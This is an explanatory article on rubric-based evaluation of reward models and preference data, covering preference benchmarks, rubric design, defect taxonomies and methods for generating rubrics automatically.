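# Rubric-based evaluation of reward models and preference data

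## What rubrics, reward models and preference benchmarks are

A rubric is a set of written criteria for judging responses. Teachers use rubrics to tell examiners what to look for in an essay, and researchers have recently used them to tell one language model how to judge another's output. Developers constantly have to decide which of two responses to the same prompt is better, both while they train a model and when they compare finished ones. A program can check many answers in mathematics and code, but not a letter of condolence or an explanation for a child. For those, developers rely on human judgment or on a model that imitates it.

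### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with a label marking one as preferred. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to collect these pairs. Labellers see a prompt and, in most cases, two responses, and they either pick the one they prefer or mark on a scale how much better it is. The preferred response is then called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

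A reward model is a model that scores or ranks responses as a stand-in for human preference. To make the commonest kind, developers copy a language model, give it a final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word, and train it on preference pairs. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one side wins:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

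Here r(A) is the reward, a number the model gives response A. If A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen response, which here is 0.31 if the labellers chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. A reward of 4.5 therefore means little without another reward from the same model to compare it with.

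In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser uses these rewards to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Developers also use rewards without further training, by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling).

A score alone doesn't show the reasons for it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one received 4.48. A copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" received 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong copy received 4.66. Length seems to have raised the last score, but someone who saw only the three numbers could not tell.

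Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* that reducing people's preferences to a single number erases their disagreements. They cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on one widely used dataset.

### From single scores to written criteria

Scalar reward models, which output a single number, came first. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models trained against a single score could raise it through length or a superficially pleasing tone without getting any better. Researchers then turned to judges, which are language models that give a verdict on a response or a pair of responses and can write out their reasoning first.

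The two categories overlap. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge's preferences can also serve as a training signal, which makes the judge a kind of reward model that works in text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys text-writing and scalar reward models and finds that, in some reasoning tasks, the text-writing ones usually beat scalar ones built on the same base model. Text-writing reward models are slower and cost more to run.

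Readers can inspect a judge's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not be what produced the verdict. Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge without explicit constraints tends to invent criticisms to justify a choice it has made on other grounds. A rubric is meant to limit this by putting the standard in writing before the judge reaches its verdict. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes the rubric, which is the standard, from the judge, which is the evaluator. A developer can therefore edit a criterion without retraining anything, or keep the rubric and swap the judge. Wang, He and colleagues object that judges with rubrics still end in a single verdict and need a lot of computation to reach it.

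One more role needs a name. A verifier is a model that decides whether a response meets one criterion. The same language model often acts as verifier and judge, checking the criteria one by one and then naming the winner. (Work on mathematical reasoning also uses "verifier" for a reward model that grades a whole solution, which causes some confusion.)

### The basic score, on one pair

Formally, a rubric is a list of K criteria, each with a weight. In the notation of *The Rules of the Game*, the verifier gives criterion j a value c_j between 0 and 1 for a prompt x and a response y. With yes-or-no criteria, 1 means that the response meets the criterion and 0 that it does not. If w_j is the weight, the basic score is the weighted share of criteria met:

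S(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j, with both sums running from j = 1 to K

Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between a rubric with four criteria and one with fifteen.

Zhang and colleagues use the prompt "Explain blockchain to my grandparents" to illustrate an unstated requirement. The prompt doesn't forbid jargon, but a good response has to avoid it. The rest of the example is invented. Response A compares a blockchain to a village notebook that every household has a copy of, so nobody can quietly change an old page. Response B is longer and has headings. It describes "an immutable distributed ledger secured by cryptographic hashing" with copies stored on many computers, and it mentions that people use it to send money abroad.

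| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that many parties hold copies of one shared record | 3 | met | met |
| Avoids technical jargon | 3 | met | not met |
| Compares the idea with something from everyday life | 1 | met | not met |
| Names something people use it for | 2 | not met | met |
| Score | | 7/9 = 0.78 | 5/9 = 0.56 |

The rubric favours A. Suppose that a human labeller preferred A as well. Preference accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which a method picks the labelled winner:

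Preference accuracy = pairs on which the pick matches the label / all pairs

Accuracy on this one pair is 1 out of 1, or 100%. Random guessing would average 50% over many pairs. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.22, though other measures do take the gap into account. Whoever designs the scoring must also decide where the weights come from and how to handle tied scores.

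### Is the rubric right, and is it applied correctly?

If the jargon criterion is deleted, response A drops to 4/6, or 0.67, and response B rises to 5/6, or 0.83. B now wins because of an error in the rubric, since the verifier's results on the three remaining criteria are all correct.

If the criterion is restored but the verifier wrongly accepts "immutable distributed ledger" as plain English, Response B scores 8/9, or 0.89, against 0.78 for A. B wins again, this time because the verifier misapplied a correct rubric.

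Preference accuracy is zero whether a criterion is missing or misapplied, so it cannot distinguish the two failures, which need different fixes. A missing criterion requires a better author or a better rubric generator (the model or pipeline that writes the rubric), because a stronger verifier would still be applying the wrong standard. A misapplied criterion requires a better verifier or clearer wording. To tell the failures apart, an evaluator has to hold either the rubric or the verifier fixed and vary the other. RubricBench, a set of preference pairs with human-written rubrics, is based on this idea. The label itself may also be wrong, or reasonable people may disagree about it. How likely that is depends on where the labels came from.

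### Collections that record what people prefer

HH-RLHF (the HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers converse with language models and choose between two responses at each turn. Workers chose the more helpful response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and they mostly decided for themselves what those words meant. The researchers used the dataset to test their training method and found that the two goals conflicted, since a model trained mainly to judge one did much worse than chance on the other.

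The direction of the harmlessness labels is easy to get wrong. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the same group, describes workers as marking the more harmless response, so anyone reusing that half of the data should check whether its labels mark the more harmless response or the more harmful one. Lambert and colleagues also put the ceiling on scores for older preference test sets, including Anthropic's, at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed, so a method that scores 65% may have little room to improve.

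*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more controlled collection of 40,476 samples on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks. Three to five human annotators judged each sample, following written guidelines. Wang, Zeng and colleagues wanted preference data for tasks too hard or too varied for the older collections, so they required relevant degrees for the science tasks, software engineering experience for code and fluency for the languages. They report very high agreement, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. However, they calculated it after keeping only the three closest annotations per sample and discarding samples on which even those three were far apart, so it is weak evidence of how often the annotators agreed initially.

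*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark meant to predict how good a language model will be after RLHF with a given reward model. One half uses human preferences, with 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote. The other half has 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled responses each, which automatic checks such as unit tests mark as correct or incorrect. To test PPE's predictions, the team trained language models with several reward models and put them on Chatbot Arena for people to vote on.

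Arena-Expert also uses user votes as preference data, but includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, launched it in November 2025. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, it is meant to tell the strongest models apart, which ordinary prompts do less well.

### A collection labelled by AI

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains no human labels. It has 63,967 prompts, each with four responses sampled from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui, Yuan and colleagues built it to avoid the cost of human feedback rather than to expose a particular weakness. GPT-4 worked from a written description of what each score from 1 to 5 meant, so the labels already rest on something close to a rubric that can be reused across many prompts.

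UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so they may inherit its errors and tastes. Wang and colleagues note in HelpSteer3 that GPT-4 picked the right response on only 86.0% of RewardBench and that it tends to favour its own writing. Agreement with UltraFeedback therefore shows that a method matches GPT-4's judgments, which may differ from people's.

### Benchmarks with a checkable reason for the label

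RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, was the first general benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a human-verified pair of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a definite reason for the label, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected response. They wanted to expose failures that older, noisier test sets hid.

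RewardBench has become less useful over time. The best models now score above 95%, and some pairs can be told apart by superficial cues, such as the different formatting of correct and incorrect answers in the mathematics problems. More seriously, Frick and colleagues found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models can pick the correct response regardless of style. For most of its roughly 1,300 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct response and the subtly wrong one, and each response comes in a concise, a detailed and a formatted version. Chat pairs were checked by human annotators, code by unit tests and mathematics against reference answers. Liu and colleagues found that when the wrong response had the more elaborate style, even leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6% accuracy, below the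 50% expected from random guessing.

JudgeBench is a small, deliberately hard benchmark of 350 response pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Tan and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o responses to each difficult question and paired a correct one with an incorrect one, using the known answers as labels. They argue against crowd labels because people short of time favour responses that sound plausible or run longer, so human preference stops being a guide to correctness on difficult questions. Each judge compares every pair in both orders and gets no credit for a pair if its choice changes. A rubric probably helps less here than elsewhere, because the difficulty lies in checking whether the final answer is correct, not in writing that criterion.

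Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* as a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most of the prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users. In five of the domains, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

RewardBench 2 uses a different labeling method in each domain. Two language models had to agree on whether a response was factually accurate, for instance, while code checked whether responses obeyed precise instructions. For safety, GPT-4o applied written rubrics and people then verified every example, so accuracy on those prompts partly measures how well one rubric agrees with another.

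The Ties domain is the exception to the one-in-four format. Its questions have several equally good answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"), so it does not suit a judge that has to pick one winner. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which compares rubric-guided judges on RewardBench 2, excludes Ties and sets aside another 500 prompts for developing its own method. It tests on the remaining 1,263 of the 1,865 prompts, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the full set.

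## Choosing the form of a rubric and writing one by hand

Most preference benchmarks include a label for each pair but no rubric, so anyone who wants to judge the pairs by written criteria has to produce the criteria first. The person or model writing them has to choose their form.

### Four choices of form

Whether to write one rubric per prompt or one for all prompts depends mostly on budget. A prompt-specific rubric can name the content that a good response needs. For example, one criterion in *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung et al., 2025) requires a memo on vaccine bonds to state that breaching the issuer's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A reusable rubric could only require "the main risks", and the verifier would have to know what those are. But a reusable rubric only has to be written once, however many prompts it covers, and it suits qualities that mean much the same for every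 prompt, such as tone or a refusal policy.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses both prompt-specific and shared criteria. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and *Medmarks* (2026) describes a subset of 3,671 conversations that uses 34 shared criteria for critical behaviour such as emergency referrals. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, uses a compromise that takes less work. Each criterion is prompt-specific but belongs to one of 11 categories, such as "handling uncertainty", so researchers can still compare models on one quality across many prompts.

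Yes-or-no criteria are easier to check than graded ones, because a graded scale needs a description of every level, and people and models often use the same scale differently. Yes-or-no criteria are less nuanced, though, and Zhang and colleagues concede that theirs may miss differences of degree in creative writing. Short yes-or-no rubrics also produce ties. Four items of equal weight allow only five possible scores, so two decent responses will often get the same one.

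Weights reduce ties and stop trivial criteria from outweighing essential ones, but how well they prevent outweighing depends on their range. ProfBench gives a critical criterion 4 points and an optional extra 1, so four extras make up for one critical failure. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses 5, 3 and 1. PRBench uses weights from −10 to +10, with negative weights for things a response should not do, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. The people setting the weights first choose one of six verbal levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then a number within that level. That seems sensible, because people can defend "critical" more easily than a 9 rather than a 7.

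The last choice is whether to look at responses before writing the rubric. Zhang and colleagues forbid it, because an author who has seen the responses may write criteria that justify a preference already formed. Tkachenko and colleagues, whose pipeline has a model write the rubric, do use sample responses. They argue that a criterion every response passes cannot separate good responses from bad ones, and that flawed responses reveal requirements the author overlooked. These positions are compatible, because an author can draft the rubric from the prompt alone and then test it on sample responses that it won't be used to judge.

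### The RubricBench procedure

RubricBench's human-written rubrics come from nine expert annotators, who worked as follows.

1. Two annotators read the prompt, without the responses, and independently write 2 to 10 items each.
2. They phrase every item as a yes-or-no question about exactly one requirement. They include requirements that the prompt only implies.
3. A senior reviewer merges the two versions, keeps the criteria that both support, and removes subjective, ambiguous or inessential ones.
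4. A further check looks for contradictions and overlaps and confirms that every item follows from the prompt.
5. The team spot-checks rubrics for safety and reasoning prompts and tries rubrics out on responses from outside the benchmark pair.

Most of the finished rubrics have four to six items. The third step favors agreement over coverage. The reviewer drops any implied requirement that only one annotator notices, even though a second annotator is likely to miss such requirements. Anyone copying the procedure could instead have the reviewer judge each of these requirements on its merits.

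### What expert rubrics cost

HealthBench, ProfBench and PRBench are the best-known large sets of expert rubrics. All three grade single responses rather than preference pairs. The figures below for HealthBench's size come from *ClinConsensus* (2026) and those for its weights from *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), both later medical papers.

| | HealthBench | ProfBench | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
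| Field | Health | Physics, chemistry, finance, consulting | Law, finance |
| Authors | 262 physicians | 38 professionals | 182 professionals |
| Prompts | 5,000 | 80 | 1,100 |
| Criteria | 48,562 | about 2,450 | 19,356 |
| Criteria per prompt | median 11 | about 15 to 60 | 10 to 30 |
| Weights | positive or negative points | 1 to 4 | −10 to +10 |

Wang and colleagues report that each ProfBench task took its author 10 to 20 hours to invent the prompt, write the rubric and grade three responses, not counting reviewers' time. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or roughly five to ten years of full-time work for one person. They also paid well, often above the going rate in these professions.

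Running the benchmark is cheap by comparison, though ProfBench costs about 7.5 cents per response and HealthBench at most 6. ProfBench reports that one run of OpenAI's o3 model costs $48 on its own tasks and up to $300 on HealthBench, and presents this as an advantage. The ProfBench run costs less in total because it generates only 640 responses (40 public tasks, 16 times each), compared with 5,000 for HealthBench.

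Experts' first drafts often needed work. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. For PRBench, independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the finished criteria. This suggests that the existing criteria are sound, but a reviewer who votes on criteria one at a time will not notice that one is missing.

Even the published examples have flaws. Akyürek and colleagues require each criterion to test exactly one thing, but in one of their sample rubrics, a criterion worth ten points requires all four steps of a list.

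### Nine defects and their repairs

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) name such flaws in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. Their taxonomy, RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy), draws on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. Experts first criticised rubrics freely, and a language model proposed categories from their criticisms. The experts then revised the categories over several rounds until further rubrics yielded no new defects.

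The first three defects in the table make graders disagree. The other six can lead graders to reward the wrong response even when they all agree. Most of the bad criteria are examples from Aich and colleagues, some of them shortened.

| Defect | Bad criterion | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language: nothing pins down a matter of taste | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" | "States the study's main finding and its sample size", as two criteria |
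| Ungrounded verification: a checkable fact, but nothing to check it against | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices | Supply the 30 correct totals |
| Non-atomic: several requirements in one item | "Clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging" | Separate criteria, each with its own points |
| Missing criteria: no item covers something the prompt requires | Only tone and grammar, for an email that needs a subject line | Add "Has a subject line" |
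| Rigid: stricter than the prompt | "Uses the pandas library", for code that reads a CSV file | "Reads quoted commas correctly" |
| Redundant: two items reward the same thing | "Clear writing" and "Writing is easy to understand" | Keep one, and say what counts as clear |
| Hackable: padding earns full marks | "At least 10 pros" | Give points only for pros that are distinct and bear on the user's decision |
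| Misaligned: grades the wrong thing | "At least 5 academic citations", for a haiku | Delete it |
| Miscalibrated weighting: minor items outweigh the main one | 5 points for the file name, 1 for the right recommendation | 5 for the recommendation, 1 for the file name |

Bad weights are easy to overlook because every criterion can be sound on its own. In the last example, a rubric for a decision memo gives 5 points each for the file name, one reported figure and clear headings, and 1 point for the correct recommendation. A memo that recommends the wrong thing can still score 15 out of 16, or 94%. The repaired rubric gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the figure and 1 for the file name, so a memo with the same mistake scores at most 4 out of 9, or 44%.

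Aich and colleagues looked for this defect in 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks. Of the 48 they could score, 10 tended to put more weight on the less essential criteria. GPT-5.5 judged which criteria were essential by playing a panel of five experts, so the result shows only that it and the rubric writers disagreed about priorities. In some of those cases, the rubric writers may have been right.

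They also tested whether a language model can spot defects in rubrics by mixing deliberately damaged rubrics with undamaged ones. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time. It judged only 18% of the undamaged rubrics healthy, and two thirds of its "misaligned" verdicts were wrong. Some of the undamaged rubrics may already have had real defects, but a model that audits rubrics probably raises many false alarms.

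### How common the defects are in medical benchmarks

That matters for *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026), which used language models to apply RIFT to expert-written medical rubrics. It used an earlier version of the taxonomy with eight defects, which combines "misaligned" and "rigid" and has no category for bad weights. The table gives the results for HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations, and for MentalHealthBench, which has 5,262 criteria. The first four rows show the share of criteria with each defect, and the last row shows the share of conversations whose rubric lacks a needed criterion.

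| Defect | HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 alone | HealthBench Professional, majority of five models | MentalHealthBench, GLM-5.3 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% | 43.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| Missing criteria | 97.7% | 89.1% | 64.0% |

These counts are unreliable. The five models barely agreed on which criteria were defective, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) averaging between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the defect. Models of the same kind agreed well, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether a response met a criterion. The defect with the highest rate among single criteria is also the one that Claude Opus 4.8 over-reported in Aich and colleagues' test. No clinician checked the verdicts. The safest reading is that defects are common enough in expert rubrics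 to be worth looking for, and that a person needs to check any list of them a model produces.

Dixit and Hosseini have firmer evidence about one defect, criteria that bundle several requirements, because they measured its effect on scores. They split each bundled criterion into separate items that shared its points equally, then had the same model grade the same responses again. On the affected HealthBench Professional conversations, splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points out of 100, because responses now got partial credit. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, because a response that met only one option no longer got full credit. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change. They did not test preference pairs, where a shift of that size on a single prompt could easily reverse which response scores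 higher.

Dixit and Hosseini advise rubric authors to split every criterion that bundles several items. This is sound advice when the criterion requires all of the items, unless a partial answer is worthless. It doesn't work when the criterion requires at least one of them. If either of two drugs is a correct prescription, a doctor who names one has answered fully, but a split rubric would take away half the points. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the rubric's author may have intended the original wording.

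### Which edits bring people and models closer

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, measured how editing a rubric changes the agreement between human and model scores. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B score student essays and responses to instructions with different versions of the rubrics, then compared the results with existing human scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two raters put a pair of items in the same order. It ranges from −1 if they never do to 1 if they always do.

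The largest gain came from asking about each criterion in a separate call to the model. On instruction-following, GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.17 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.17 to 0.45. When asked about all the criteria in one call, the models leaned heavily towards "yes". The benefit of separate calls was smaller on essays, where GPT-4o sometimes did better with a single call.

Adding context and three scored examples (one good, one middling, one poor) helped GPT-4o on every essay criterion. For word choice on one essay question, tau rose from 0.45 with separate calls alone to 0.55 with these additions. Llama got worse on several criteria for that question, and on instruction-following the examples made little difference to either model's yes-or-no answers. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed because the example essays answered the same question as the essays being scored, whereas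 the instruction-following examples came from other instructions with other criteria. Examples from the same prompt are probably worth adding, but they should be tested on the model that will use them.

Breaking an overall judgment into parts did not reliably help. On an essay question with a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people better on four of five separate criteria than on the overall score. On the two questions with simpler rubrics, it agreed less well on all eight criteria than on the overall score. On instruction-following, GPT-4o's tau was 0.54 for a single score from 1 to 5 and 0.46 for separate yes-or-no answers. Part of that gap may arise because tau cannot reach 1 when people answer only yes or no and the model's ratings are fractions. Huynh and colleagues also blame the way the parts were combined, because a plain share of "yes" answers ignores that some requirements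 matter more. That is plausible, but they did not try a weighted share.

Both models are old by now, and the study covers two tasks in English. *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for research reports, also found that concrete examples helped, and that letting a language model elaborate the criteria hurt, according to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026). *Agreement Without Alignment* itself found that when rubrics were clarified without consulting human labels, judges agreed more with one another but no more with people. An editor who tracks only whether judges agree could therefore make a rubric more consistent without making it more accurate, so each round of edits needs to be tested on responses that people have scored.

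## Generating a rubric for a single prompt

Few teams can afford an expert-written rubric for every prompt in a large preference benchmark, but a language model can draft one in seconds. Most methods that need no training start from such a draft and differ mainly in how they check the quality of its criteria.

### Writing the rubric in one pass

In direct prompting, the model gets the user's prompt and some advice on writing criteria, then returns a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) says the criteria should reflect expert knowledge or a good substitute for it, cover several aspects of quality, including common mistakes, and be weighted by importance. A verifier should also be able to check each criterion without outside knowledge.

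A criterion often has to contain the answer to be checkable in that way. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) gives its generator the example of "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as a bad criterion and "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as a good one. The verifier no longer has to supply the fact itself, but the generator has to get it right. If the generator gets a fact wrong, the rubric will reward every response that makes the same mistake.

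Several methods are variations on direct prompting. In TICK (2024) and RocketEval (2025), a model turns the prompt into a checklist for grading responses. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that these checklists improved average preference accuracy over plain direct prompting by only 0.6 and 2.2 points. CheckEval starts from dimensions that people have chosen, such as coherence, and breaks them into yes-or-no questions. It probably suits a recurring task, such as summarising news, better than a request whose requirements nobody has foreseen.

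RubricRAG (2026) retrieves rubrics for similar prompts and shows them to the generator as examples, so it needs a stock of good rubrics to start with. Tkachenko and colleagues tried a similar method, adding expert rubrics from other tasks in the same dataset to their generator's instructions, and saw no improvement. They suspect that requirements differ too much between tasks, and that their instructions already contained most of what the examples could add. The method might work better with short instructions and very similar prompts.

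A rubric written in a single pass can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o judge JudgeBench pairs with and without rubrics that it had written from the prompt alone. Accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with one, which is worse than random guessing. In their scoring, a response wins only if its score is strictly higher, so ties may well count as errors, and vague rubrics produce many ties. Yang and colleagues give half credit for a tie, and their directly prompted rubrics reached 67.3% on JudgeBench, though with newer models. Ties therefore probably contributed as much to the drop as bad criteria did.

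Showing the generator sample responses before it wrote the rubric raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 66.8%. With the same change, its accuracy on PPE's human preferences was 64.7%, still below the 67.1% it scored without a rubric.

### Splitting criteria that most responses meet

Shen and colleagues' own method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), makes more use of the sample responses by finding criteria that most of them meet and repeatedly splitting those criteria into narrower ones.

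1. The generator reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drafts a rubric. On JudgeBench the average draft has 7.4 criteria.
2. A verifier checks each criterion against each sample. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the generator proposes two narrower ones.
3. A misalignment filter removes criteria that favour responses from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over responses from GPT-4o.
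4. A redundancy filter asks a model whether existing criteria already cover at least 70% of a new criterion's meaning, and drops it if so. A similar check removes criteria that contradict existing ones.
5. The splitting and filtering repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

By the third round, the average rubric has about 20 criteria. RRD then weights them so that overlapping criteria don't dominate the score.

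Good responses often share a feature because it is essential, and splitting an essential criterion can add requirements that nobody asked for. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the user requests a sales email about website speed that is, in effect, "as short as possible". The first draft of the rubric has seven criteria, one of which limits the email to 100 words. The finished rubric has 30, including criteria that reward a metaphor, a free audit, case studies, a named company or study, and a description of techniques such as caching. The word limit is gone, and only a vague item about concise language remains. No short email could meet most of these criteria. In another example, the user asks how many apples are left, and the finished rubric gives credit for storytelling.

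Neither filter would necessarily catch this. GPT-4o is more likely than Llama3-8B to include a case study in an email, so the misalignment filter would tend to keep that criterion. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. For such prompts, they recommend switching it off, exempting the affected criteria or comparing several strong models. Duplicates are also hard to filter out. Tkachenko and colleagues tried to remove them with language models but could not find a good balance. They lost distinct criteria when they deleted everything any model flagged, and kept duplicates when they deleted only what every model flagged.

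Shen and colleagues also varied where the sample responses came from. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench with RRD's best weighting.

| Source of the sample responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o only | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o and Llama3.1-8B | 60.3% |

The RRD paper credits the variety of reasoning styles, but Gemini alone did almost as well as the mixture, so the quality of the responses seems to matter more. The JudgeBench responses all come from GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a stronger model, and a generator that reads its responses can put information from them into the criteria. RRD gains 17.7 points over judging without a rubric, but 11 of those points disappear when GPT-4o has only its own samples to work from. A fairer no-rubric baseline would let the judge read the Gemini responses too.

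The stopping rule matters much less. Stopping after 5 rejected proposals gave 71.4%, and stopping after 20 gave 73.1%. This 1.7-point difference is smaller than the standard error of each figure, which is about 2.4 points on 350 pairs, so stopping early is a reasonable way to save money.

### Contrasting the two best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed Chasing the Tail for training, where a rubric's score serves as the reward. They argue that misranking excellent responses can ruin the result, while confusing bad responses with terrible ones does little harm. In their model of training, a response's influence is proportional to exp(u/β), where u is its reward, from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the trained model has to stay to the original. If β is 0.2, a response with a reward of 1 has exp(5), or about 148, times the influence of one with a reward of 0.

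GPT-4.1 first writes a weighted rubric from the prompt alone. A verifier uses the rubric to score a pool of responses from strong models and picks the two highest-scoring ones. GPT-4.1 then reads both responses and the rubric, and is told that the rubric doesn't separate good responses well enough. It may add, rewrite, split or delete criteria. The fullest version runs this loop four times with a pool of 16 responses drawn from models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

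In a medical example, two responses correctly diagnose a blood clot in a vein behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds 2 points for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis and 1 point for mentioning other nerves the clot may affect. Only one response meets these criteria, so it now leads 25 to 22 out of 27.

GPT-4.1 generates the new criteria without being told which of the two responses is better, and no step like RRD's misalignment filter checks them afterwards. The method therefore depends on GPT-4.1 to recognise which differences between the responses matter. To test this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared rubric scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences on 1,000 prompts, using "strong" pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B and "weak" pairs from the base version of that model.

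| Rubric | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Revised on one pair from a good model | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Revised on one pair from a better model | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Revised on four pairs from the better model | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Revised on four pairs from varied strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better responses do seem to produce better rubrics for strong pairs, the pairs that matter most, where accuracy rises by nearly nine points. But ties count as errors, and the first draft probably produces many of them. Breaking those ties at random would also have raised accuracy, so some of the gain may not reflect better judgment. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and supplied the labels, so the table measures agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose to use one model for both to keep disagreements between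 models out of the comparison.

### Adding criteria and pruning them

Rubricon, the pipeline from Tkachenko and colleagues, combines checks like these with a search for what the draft missed. It requires sample responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Their experiments used five from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B.

The central measure is the strong–weak edge, which Tkachenko and colleagues adapted from RRD's misalignment filter. For a criterion c,

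e(c) = average pass rate of the stronger model's responses − average pass rate of the weaker model's responses

The verifier judges each response three times, so a response's pass rate can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Here is a made-up calculation with three criteria for a request to explain blockchain to someone's grandparents.

| Criterion | Five strong responses | Three weak responses | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
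| Avoids technical jargon | 1, 1, 1, 2/3, 1/3 (average 0.80) | 2/3, 1/3, 0 (average 0.33) | +0.47 |
| Names something people use it for | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 1.00) | 1, 1, 1 (average 1.00) | 0 |
| Stays under 150 words | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 (average 0.40) | 1, 1, 0 (average 0.67) | −0.27 |

The average edge of this rubric is 0.07. The jargon criterion favors stronger models, while the second criterion doesn't distinguish them from weaker ones. Rubricon removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, so it would delete the length criterion. That may be a mistake, since grandparents might prefer a short explanation. The edge measures what stronger models tend to do, and they tend to write more.

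The pipeline has three stages.

**Generate and select.** The generator writes five drafts independently, and Rubricon keeps the one with the highest average edge.

**Add.** Four steps then look for missing criteria:

- Gap fill takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- Prompt coverage breaks the prompt into separate requirements and adds criteria for any that the rubric doesn't fully cover.
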